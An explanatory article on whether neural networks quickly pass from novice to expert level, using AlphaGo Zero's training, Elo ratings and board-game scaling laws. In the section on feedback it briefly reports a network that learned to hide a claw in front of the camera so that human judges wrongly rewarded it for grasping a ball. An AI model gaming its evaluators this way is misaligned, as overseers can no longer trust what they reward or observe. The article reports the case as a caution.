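# How quickly neural networks may go from novice to expert performance

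## What is the argument, and what would make it true?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples or practice instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some forecasters argue that once a network outperforms human novices at a task, it will probably overtake the best human experts soon afterwards. A novice knows the basics of the task but has little practice, while an expert is among the best-trained people at it, such as a professional player or a specialist with years of experience. The human range is the span of performance from novices to the best people, and the crossing time is how long machines take to get through it. These forecasters expect short crossing times because human ability stays roughly the same while engineers can keep giving the machine more computing power and more to learn from.

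The usual illustration is the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that DeepMind's program of that name began with random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. One result in one game can support a forecast about medicine or programming only if tasks in those fields resemble Go in the ways that made the result possible.

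### How a network gets better

A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together determine its output for each input. A training run is one continuous period in which a computer adjusts those parameters, a little at a time, so that the outputs score better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. It grows when engineers use more chips, use faster chips or train for longer.

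The source of the score matters too. In imitation learning, the network scores better the more closely it reproduces what people wrote or did. Early versions of AlphaGo started this way, training on thousands of human games. In reinforcement learning, the network tries things, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens this to operant conditioning. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system practises against copies of itself. In the loop Silver and Hassabis describe, the network and a search program together play games against themselves. Training then tunes the network to predict the moves and the winner, and the search uses the improved network in the next round. Each round makes both the player and its opponent slightly stronger, so the practice never becomes too easy.

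Large language models mix these methods. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) pictured a future system as a network that first learns to predict a large body of data and is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards that stand in for human judgements. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which never imitated anyone, such a system learns largely by imitation at first and by trial and error later.

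### Four premises

Written out, the argument needs four things to be true. Each comes with the question that tests it.

1. Skill keeps rising as training compute and data grow. (How much compute does it take to close a given gap?)
2. Nothing in the method stops the rise at human level. (Does learning from human examples stop at human level?)
3. The distance from novice to expert is small compared with the rate of improvement. (How far apart are novices and experts, and how long have machines taken to cross the range, before language models and since?)
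4. The data and feedback that the improvement needs remain available. (What happens where feedback is slow, costly or disputed?)

The hour-by-hour record of AlphaGo Zero matters because all four premises held there at once. A forecaster who sees a system pass novice level has to judge which of the premises hold for that task. If skill stops rising or hits a ceiling, or the system runs out of feedback, it may never pass the experts. If only the premise about distance fails, it will still pass them, but not soon. Even where all four hold, a system that beats experts on a test may not beat them at the whole job, so its performance on the job has to be checked separately.

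### Does skill keep rising with compute?

Answering this takes a scale for skill, and games have a good one. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player leads another by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%.

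The formula helps check verbal claims about how much stronger one player is than another. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess as well as Go, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says it crushed Stockfish, then the leading chess program. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so its score was 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points.

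The clearest evidence that skill rises with compute comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero-style players and found that one with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of roughly 120 points per doubling. Performance changed smoothly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes rating as proportional to the logarithm of training compute and reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. This relation supports the argument by making progress predictable, but it also counts against it, because each equal gain in skill requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

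A single training run also won't necessarily keep improving for as long as it continues. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have long tails with very little improvement. They suspected that the networks were too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Networks up to a hundred times bigger would have reached a higher rating in the same training time if the paper's formula applies to Go, chess and shogi, though they warn that it might not, since these games are much larger than the ones they studied. So the premise is about engineers increasing network size and compute together.

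The evidence is weaker outside games. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models recent progress as the product of two technologies, the base language model and later training in step-by-step reasoning. New technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction, and on this model exponential progress ends without further breakthroughs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario, developed with the OECD, in which capabilities stay largely unchanged to 2030, perhaps because larger training runs bring diminishing returns or because investment falls. Capabilities did continue to improve in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts among the year's results, many with computer-checked proofs. Progress could still stall later, which would make the premise false for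 any task on which machines had not yet passed the experts.

### Is there a ceiling at human level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, opened his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* with the example of Go. AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day of self-play, without human games to copy. Yudkowsky concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". He was arguing against the expectation that a machine would learn from people until it matched them and then struggle because it had no one left to learn from.

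This counterexample shows that a learner can keep improving after it runs out of human teachers. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where a machine cannot generate its own practice, and the essay does not specify those tasks in its first point. Surpassing the experts may also mean less than it sounds. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* notes that AlphaZero's chess mostly agreed with human theory and revealed no secret winning shortcuts.

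Google DeepMind has since made the absence of a ceiling a planning assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that advances in AI will not cease once a system matches the most capable human at a given task. They support this "no human ceiling" assumption with three claims:

- AI systems have already shown superhuman performance on several tasks, including chess, Go, shogi and predicting the shapes of proteins.
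- AI development is moving towards more general and flexible systems, so superhuman performance should spread to more tasks.
- They know of no principled argument why improvement would cease at parity with the best people.

For chess, Shah and colleagues compare the top program's 2024 rating of 3643 with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. The 761-point gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8%, but this figure is rough because programs and people are rated on separate lists. Superhuman chess shows that human performance is not a ceiling in every domain. The claim about generality supports the argument less, since a system can be broad and still fall short of experts in every field, and Shah and colleagues grant that the general systems of the time were mostly well below expert level. They also looked for a counterargument and did not find one, which they call "somewhat anecdotal"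 evidence.

There are also positive reasons to expect AI to surpass human level. Ngo and colleagues argue that biology constrains the size and speed of brains, that human working memory is severely limited, and that evolution fitted people to ancestral environments, not to programming or running a business. It would be a coincidence if the best humans were near the upper limit of what is possible. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, judge a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. Genewein returned to the subject in November, and *What comes after AGI?* (2026) lists the scaling of models and data as one of four routes beyond human level.

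The main objection is that training data may only let AI replicate human behaviour, a worry that *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. This would limit the performance of a system that learns only by imitation. The objection doesn't apply to self-play, which involves no imitation, and how far it applies to systems that combine the two methods is an empirical question.

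### Where do the data and feedback come from?

A computer can play any number of games of Go, and the rules let it determine the winner of each one correctly with little computation. Few jobs provide automatic feedback so readily. Human judges can provide feedback instead, but they make mistakes that a network can learn to exploit. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a network for grabbing a ball with a claw. The network learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The judges rewarded this, so more compute would have made the network better at appearing to grasp the ball.

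*Making AI Inevitable* raises the possibility that a system learning from its own output will only repeat itself. In Go the final score prevents this, because the winner does not depend on the network's evaluation of its own moves. Levine (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether models could make their own useful data without a game. One model wrote small programs that output strings of data, and a second model learned to predict those strings. The first was rewarded for strings at the limit of what the second could predict. Neither was trained on any natural data, yet the second model's predictions of natural data improved in a regular way as compute grew. This is some evidence that useful data need not be limited to human records, though Levine calls the work an initial proof of concept, and better prediction is a long way from expert skill.

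Investors are backing the same hope. David Silver, who co-wrote DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Kahn, the company reached a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026. Informed people evidently take the premise seriously, but their investment doesn't show that it is true.

### Quickly, by which clock?

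The absence of a ceiling doesn't establish how fast networks will improve, so the argument also relies on the premise that the human range is narrow compared with the rate of improvement. As a suggestive comparison, Ngo and colleagues note that human brains are only three times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet people vastly outthink them, and that neural networks regularly triple in size. But the effect of a tripling depends on the task. If the Hex result holds steadily, a player with three times its opponent's compute wins about 75% of games, which is a solid advantage but far smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees.

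A rate also needs a unit of time, and people who disagree about whether progress is quick are often reading different clocks.

One way to measure how quickly a network learns is to count the hours in its training run. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* gives nine hours for AlphaZero's chess training and 40 days for AlphaGo Zero's full run, compared with months for the earlier system. These times depend heavily on how many chips share the work. AlphaZero's training was highly parallel, so a single computer would have needed far longer to do the same arithmetic. Training compute is therefore a fairer measure of how much work it took to learn the skill.

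Another way to measure the speed is to count the calendar years a whole field takes to move from novice-level to expert-level machines. That period includes many separate training runs, and between them engineers buy hardware and improve their methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", while warning that the true figure could be well above or below that. They leave open how much this growth improves ability. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, ability grows linearly. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Moving from human novice to human expert level could take years in the first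 case and months in the second.

The last clock measures the effort people put into finding methods that work at all. AlphaGo Zero looks slow on this one. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* traces ideas behind AlphaGo to the 1990s, including self-play training in 1997 and a network that narrowed down the candidate moves in 1999. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon. A forecaster who starts counting at AlphaGo Zero's first random move includes its days of training but leaves out the decades of research before them.

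Progress may also require increasing research effort. *Making AI Inevitable* cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means a field must double its effort over that period to keep its pace. AI could supply some of that effort, and Genewein and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between two exponential trends whose difference is hard to measure early on. In their planning, Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. But they set no limit on progress per calendar year, because AI systems that do research could fit a great deal of effort into very little time.

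## What did AlphaGo Zero do, hour by hour?

Three versions of AlphaGo preceded AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, calls them AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. It had one network that proposed moves and another that judged positions. The move network learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. The other network learned to predict the winner of games that the move network played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, which had a similar design with larger networks, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

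AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero use the same network design, search and training method, but only Master started from human games and included board features chosen by programmers in its input.

### The training loop

The network in AlphaGo Zero takes as input the positions of each player's stones, both now and over the previous few turns, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

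The program doesn't play directly from those probabilities. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations. During training the search made 1,600 trips down the tree for every move, in about 0.4 seconds. At each position on the way down, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, "total visits" is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and the constant k sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. As N grows, that term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

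When a trip reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for every move along the path. After the last trip, the program counts how often the search chose each move from the current position. These counts give a new set of probabilities, π. Silver and colleagues note that π usually favours much stronger moves than p does, because π includes the results of looking ahead.

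The program picks each move using π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead. AlphaGo Zero could not rely on such an agreement, so it trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which score any final position mechanically.

Each position from the game becomes a training example, with π and z as the targets. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

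l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all the moves. The term (z − v)² penalises wrong estimates of the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is 0.8², or 0.64.

The term −Σ π log p penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the penalty is about 1.18. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in these runs). It discourages extreme parameter values, which helps to stop the network from memorising its examples.

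After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best network. The best network then generated the next 25,000 games. At the start of each search, the program added random noise to the move probabilities so that it would occasionally try moves to which the network had given a low probability.

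Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reconstruction of the method at Facebook, suggest how a network can start learning from random games. Near the end of a game, the search can reach final positions, where the rules determine the winner, so even an untrained network gets sound targets for the last few moves. Once the network evaluates those positions well, the search can use those evaluations a little earlier in the game, and so on back to the opening. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The network learned the opening later than the rest, but it learned the middle game and the endgame at almost the same pace.

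The search also gives the network much more feedback than the game's single result would, because every position has its own π to learn from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, contrasts this with the simplest reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model may write more than 100,000 words or word fragments before it gets a score. The training then has to work out which of them led to the right answer.

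### The first three days

The first run lasted about 72 hours, without human intervention. In that time the program played 4.9 million games against itself, about 68,000 an hour. The right-hand column of the table is based on an assumed steady rate of play.

| Hours of training | What the games or tests showed | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Greedy capturing of stones, much like a human beginner | 0.2 million |
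| 19 | The fundamentals of keeping groups alive, influence and territory | 1.3 million |
| 36 | A higher rating than AlphaGo Lee | 2.5 million |
| 70 | A balanced game with several battles, won by half a point | 4.8 million |
| 72 | 100 wins to 0 in a match against AlphaGo Lee | 4.9 million |

By these figures, AlphaGo Zero went from playing like a beginner to being rated above a program that had beaten a champion in about 33 hours. The starting point is much less certain than the end. The descriptions of its play at 3, 19 and 70 hours are DeepMind's interpretation of one fast game from each stage, and nobody tested the early networks against human novices. The 36-hour mark comes from ratings at 0.4 seconds a move. Only the final result comes from a full match, played under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time per player plus overtime.

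Silver and colleagues also tracked joseki, the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners. After 10 hours the program preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played a sequence common among professionals, and it later switched to a variation of its own.

AlphaGo Zero did not learn things in the order people do. One of the first tactics a beginner learns is the ladder, in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often across the board. Whether the ladder works can depend on a stone far from where it starts. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only much later in training, which surprised its developers. Tian and colleagues tested their own program on 100 ladder positions, and it still made mistakes late in its training, even with four times as much search. This makes it hard to say when such a system passes novice level.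 At 19 hours, AlphaGo Zero may have judged territory well and still misread a ladder that a beginner would get right.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's progress as smooth. The Facebook program's strength varied considerably from one saved version to the next, and a rating computed from successive versions hid some of this variation. Such a rating rises whenever a version beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older ones. DeepMind's curve is less affected, because its evaluation also included games against outside programs with fixed ratings. Still, a smooth rating curve doesn't guarantee steady improvement in every part of the skill.

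### The 40-day run and the ratings

DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero, again from random moves, with a network about twice as deep. This run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The two runs are easy to mix up. The three-day program won the 100–0 match, but the rating usually given for AlphaGo Zero, 5,185, is from the 40-day run.

The ratings below come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. A GPU is a graphics chip that also suits neural networks, and a TPU is a chip Google designed for them.

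| Program | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

DeepMind tied this scale to human players by including the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Without them, games among related programs would have made the ratings unrealistically high. At the top of the scale, AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies an expected score of 87%, close to the 89 games it won in a separate 100-game match with two hours per player.

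The 100–0 result is harder to convert into points, because a clean sweep only sets a lower limit on the winner's lead. A player who wins 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning 100 games in a row, and a 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. So the three-day program was probably at least 600 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee.

DeepMind obtained the lowest rating in the table by having the 40-day network play its most probable move, with no search. The network alone came out slightly below AlphaGo Fan and 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, a gap at which it would win about 2% of games. Adding search during play raised its rating by 2,130 points. The network was superhuman only when combined with a program that could look ahead, which requires knowing exactly what position each move leads to. The rules of Go determine this, but in most jobs nobody can compute the consequences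 of an action so exactly.

### Human games and network design

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human play, using games by amateurs on the online server KGS. This imitation network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training and finished much stronger. The imitation network remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. The self-taught network was better at predicting who won those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

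Human games gave a head start of less than a day, and predicting human moves was a poor measure of playing strength. The comparison doesn't show that human data does harm, because the imitator learned from amateurs and didn't train by self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Master combined human games with self-play and still lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handmade features, so its loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

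Another experiment tested the network's design separately from the way it learned. DeepMind trained four versions of the network on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Two used AlphaGo Lee's older layers, and two used a residual design, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Within each pair, one version had separate networks for moves and evaluations, and the other had a single network for both. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

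If the two gains add up, they total roughly 1,200 points, compared with a gap of 1,446 between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. The conditions differed, so the comparison is inexact, but much of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee probably came from better network design. Researchers had developed the residual design for image recognition.

### What the three-day figure leaves out

Lee Sedol himself did not play in the 100–0 match, and all the tests in DeepMind's paper were against other programs. The inference to human players is still a strong one, since AlphaGo Zero also beat Master, which had won 60 games out of 60 against professionals. Later work tested the method on people directly. An early version of the Facebook program played 20 games against four of the world's top 30 players and won them all, even though the players had no time limit and the program had 50 seconds a move.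 (Other researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting particular weaknesses.)

Random play also understates what the project started with, because only the network's parameters were random. The designers had already spent at least two years working on AlphaGo. They gave the program the exact rules, a network that matched the grid of the board, and the knowledge that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, which let them turn every position into eight training examples. They also tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, and the 72 hours don't include that run.

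The four TPUs also cause confusion, because they were in the machine that played the matches. Training used 64 GPUs to adjust the network and an undisclosed number of machines to play the self-play games. Finishing 4.9 million games in 72 hours meant completing about 19 every second. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games must have been in progress at any one time, all producing training data for a single network.

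People can't pool their practice like this. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games, and nearly 8,000 years to play the 29 million of the longer run. At three hours, when AlphaGo Zero still played like a beginner, it had already played some 200,000 games, which would take the same person 56 years. Tian and colleagues conclude that their program also needed orders of magnitude more games than a professional to reach the same level. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly in calendar time but very slowly per game, so such a run would not have been possible in a field where each attempt takes a week or costs a thousand dollars.

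### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero's run did not depend on luck or on some peculiarity of Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (the Japanese relative of chess) and trained a separate network for each. They no longer exploited the symmetries of the Go board, and they let the newest network generate the games without first requiring it to beat the best one so far.

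AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours. In Go, it trained for 13 days and then won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Every independent training run reached similar performance. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of these results, acknowledges that systems with very high skill at one task often fail when the task changes slightly.

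The hour counts are also less reliable than they look. The first version of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. The final version gives 30 hours and 74,000 steps. The second run thus took nearly four times as long, with fewer than half as many updates to the network. Both runs used 5,000 TPUs to play the games, so 30 hours is equivalent to about 17 years on one TPU.

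Small changes in training procedure can matter as much as hardware. Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours each, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the other with AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero version beat the other 100 games to 0. The researchers attributed this to its training never having to stop and wait for test matches.

### Independent copies and falling costs

DeepMind did not release its code or its trained networks, but outsiders rebuilt the programs from the published descriptions, and the method worked for them too. Volunteers pooled spare time on their own computers to create Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. The chess project took months to reach grandmaster level, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, and beat its first grandmaster in April 2018. The Chinese company Tencent built a strong Go program, PhoenixGo,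 on AlphaGo Zero's design, and *Learning to Play* (2026) lists it among several reimplementations.

Early copies of AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of computing power. Facebook's program, ELF OpenGo, took nine days on 2,000 GPUs to become superhuman, and Facebook AI (2019) expected that most researchers would lack the computing power to repeat the result, even with the code.

The computation needed then fell quickly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also starts from random play and uses no human games. KataGo overtook Facebook's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so that Facebook's program used. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years. If all 5,000 chips had worked for the full 13 days, the total would be 178, so the amount of computation AlphaZero used remains uncertain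 by a factor of about four.

To see where KataGo's saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time in shorter training runs and estimated how much longer the program then needed to reach the same strength.

- Searching deeply on only a quarter of the moves, and quickly on the rest, produces more finished games for the same computation. Without this, training took 1.37 times as long.
- Layers that summarise the whole board help the network relate distant stones. Removing them cost a factor of 1.60.
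- KataGo also predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board, so a lost game reveals which area the network misjudged. Without these extra targets, training took 1.65 times as long.
- Some Go-specific help, including input that marks ladders, was worth a factor of 1.55.

Together with two smaller techniques, these give a combined factor of about 9. Wu suspects that longer tests would have given a larger figure, and attributes some of the remaining difference to how the programs were built. The general techniques account for a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones for about 2.6, so only part of the saving might carry over to other tasks. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, major bug fixes and some minor optimisations also let KataGo's second run overtake the week-long first run in just over three days, on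 slightly less hardware.

Wu notes that several other people had already used the code to reach strong amateur level or better from nothing, in days, on a single GPU. In the simpler game of Othello, *OLIVAW* (2021) reports a program in the style of AlphaGo Zero that reached the level of the world's best players using ordinary hardware and free cloud services.

KataGo's developers kept training it after it became superhuman, and most of the computing went into that later stage. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the version that first overtook Facebook's program.

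By 2026 one person could do the work. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that what had taken DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now took a few thousand dollars of rented computing, thanks to AI systems that write code. *AutoGo*, the project's published code, gives the best model's win rate against a recent release of KataGo as 77%.

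## How much compute does it take to close a given gap?

A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes as compute, data or network size grows. Researchers usually fit the formula to results from many small systems and use it to predict how larger ones will perform. For a board game, such a formula converts a gap in Elo points into an amount of compute. The time needed to close the gap then depends on how quickly that compute becomes available.

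### Hex

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different points in training and rated them by having them play about 700 million games against one another. Jones gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Each network's rating therefore shows how far it is from perfect play, which nobody can measure in Go.

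In each training run, the network's rating followed a rough S-shape, starting at random play, rising and then levelling off. Jones then took the best rating that any network reached with each amount of compute. This best rating rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it reaches perfect play. No single run follows this trend all the way, because the best network to train depends on the amount of compute.

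A larger board shifts the line without changing its slope. Each extra row and column widens the gap between random and perfect play by 500 points and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, which multiply the compute by about 118,000. Results from the small boards predicted those on the larger ones well, so in Hex at least, experiments that use little compute can predict how much a harder version of the task will need.

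The rule that a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of games is a rounded version of this result. A slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute gives 150 points per doubling, which predicts a win rate of 70%. A win rate of two thirds corresponds to 120 points per doubling, or only 400 per tenfold increase. Jones mentions a toy game that gives exactly two thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Playing Hex may amount to a similar search through a pool of strategies, but Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence.

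Compute used during play can also substitute for training. Jones varied how many positions the search examined before each move, from 1 to 512. Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less playing compute, until the search was down to one position. A developer whose system will play millions of games should therefore favour training, while someone who needs one very strong game can use a longer search. Language models offer a similar choice. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern already seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer.

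### Connect Four and Pentago

An Elo rating is the logarithm of a simpler quantity, playing strength. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first has an expected score of γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare this to a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and one draw decides the game. The rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so a rating that rises in a straight line with log compute means that

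γ is proportional to C^α

where C is training compute and α is the number of Elo points per tenfold, divided by 400. If α is 1, twice the compute buys twice the tickets and wins two thirds of games.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros measured α for Connect Four and Pentago, repeating each training run six times from different random starting points. α was 0.55 for both games, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 220 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute then has only 1.46 times as many tickets and wins 59% of games. For Hex, they calculate an α of about 1.3.

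Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. The number of possible moves is probably not the cause, since a player has at most 7 in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, yet both games gave the same α. Network design may be, because Jones varied both the depth and the width of the networks while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. They also caution that better-tuned training might change their figures. The slope thus depends on the training method as well as on the game.

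Their results also give the best network size for a given compute budget. The best size grows about fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute, and training should stop long before the rating levels off. A rating that levels off in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the skill itself is near a limit.

### Why strength grows this way, and where the pattern breaks

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros looked for a cause. Zipf's law says that the nth most common item in a collection appears roughly 1/n as often as the most common one. Words in English follow this law, and so did the positions in the games these programs played. A few opening positions came up many times, while most positions came up once.

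A theory of language models connects this pattern to diminishing returns. It assumes that a network learns pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are useful, and that each takes up the same amount of the network's capacity. Each new piece is therefore useful less often than the last and improves the average result by less. The game-playing networks partly fit the theory. They evaluated the most common positions best, even though those positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by search. When the researchers changed how randomly the programs chose their moves, the frequencies of the positions and the slope of the scaling law changed together. But accuracy declined gradually from common to rare positions, without the sharp steps that the theory predicts. There is still no complete theory of scaling in reinforcement learning.

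The pattern did not hold in checkers or in Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Ratings in both games rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Players keep removing pieces, so different games often end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common in the training data. The largest Oware networks got better at these easy endings but worse at openings. Different training settings raised the Oware ratings, so the networks had not reached the best possible play. Neumann and Gros note that games of chess and Go don't converge on a few endings, which makes the same failure less likely there. Still, a forecaster can't assume that a bigger network will do better on a task if nobody has tried one on it.

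### A 2,000-point gap in hours or in years

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice and an expert at some game are 2,000 Elo points apart, and that each doubling of compute adds 120 points. Closing the gap takes 2,000 / 120, or about 16.7 doublings, which multiplies compute by about 100,000.

A training run on a fixed set of chips has used 100,000 times as much compute after about 28 hours as it had after one second. A whole field takes far longer to increase its compute by that factor, because it starts from the largest run it can already do. If the compute in its largest runs doubles every six months, the increase takes 16.6 doublings, or about eight years.

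The same gap under the same scaling law can therefore take days or years to close. If a novice-level program was saved early in a training run with plenty of chips and time left, expert level may be a day away. If it is the final result of the largest run anyone could pay for, gaining the next 2,000 points requires more hardware or better methods. In the example, gaining another 2,000 points by continuing the run on the same chips would take more than 300 years.

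AlphaGo Zero improved much faster than the example would suggest. Between hour 3, when it played like a beginner, and hour 36, when its rating passed AlphaGo Lee's, its cumulative compute grew only about 12-fold. At 120 points per doubling, that would add 430 points, and the earlier version would still score 8% against the later one. No beginner would score that well against the program that beat Lee Sedol. The S-shaped runs in Hex suggest an explanation. Early in training, a large network plays worse than a small one would with the same compute, so it has to improve faster than the frontier to catch up. A steep stretch in one run therefore overstates how much the next 12-fold increase in compute will improve play.

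The slope matters even more. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. The table applies the slopes from that paper and from the training experiments to the same 2,000-point gap.

| Where the slope comes from | Elo points per tenfold | Compute multiplied by | Years, if compute doubles every six months |
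|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, fitted frontier | 500 | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| Twice the compute wins two thirds | 400 | 100,000 | 8.3 |
| Historical Go programs | 246 | 140 million | 13.5 |
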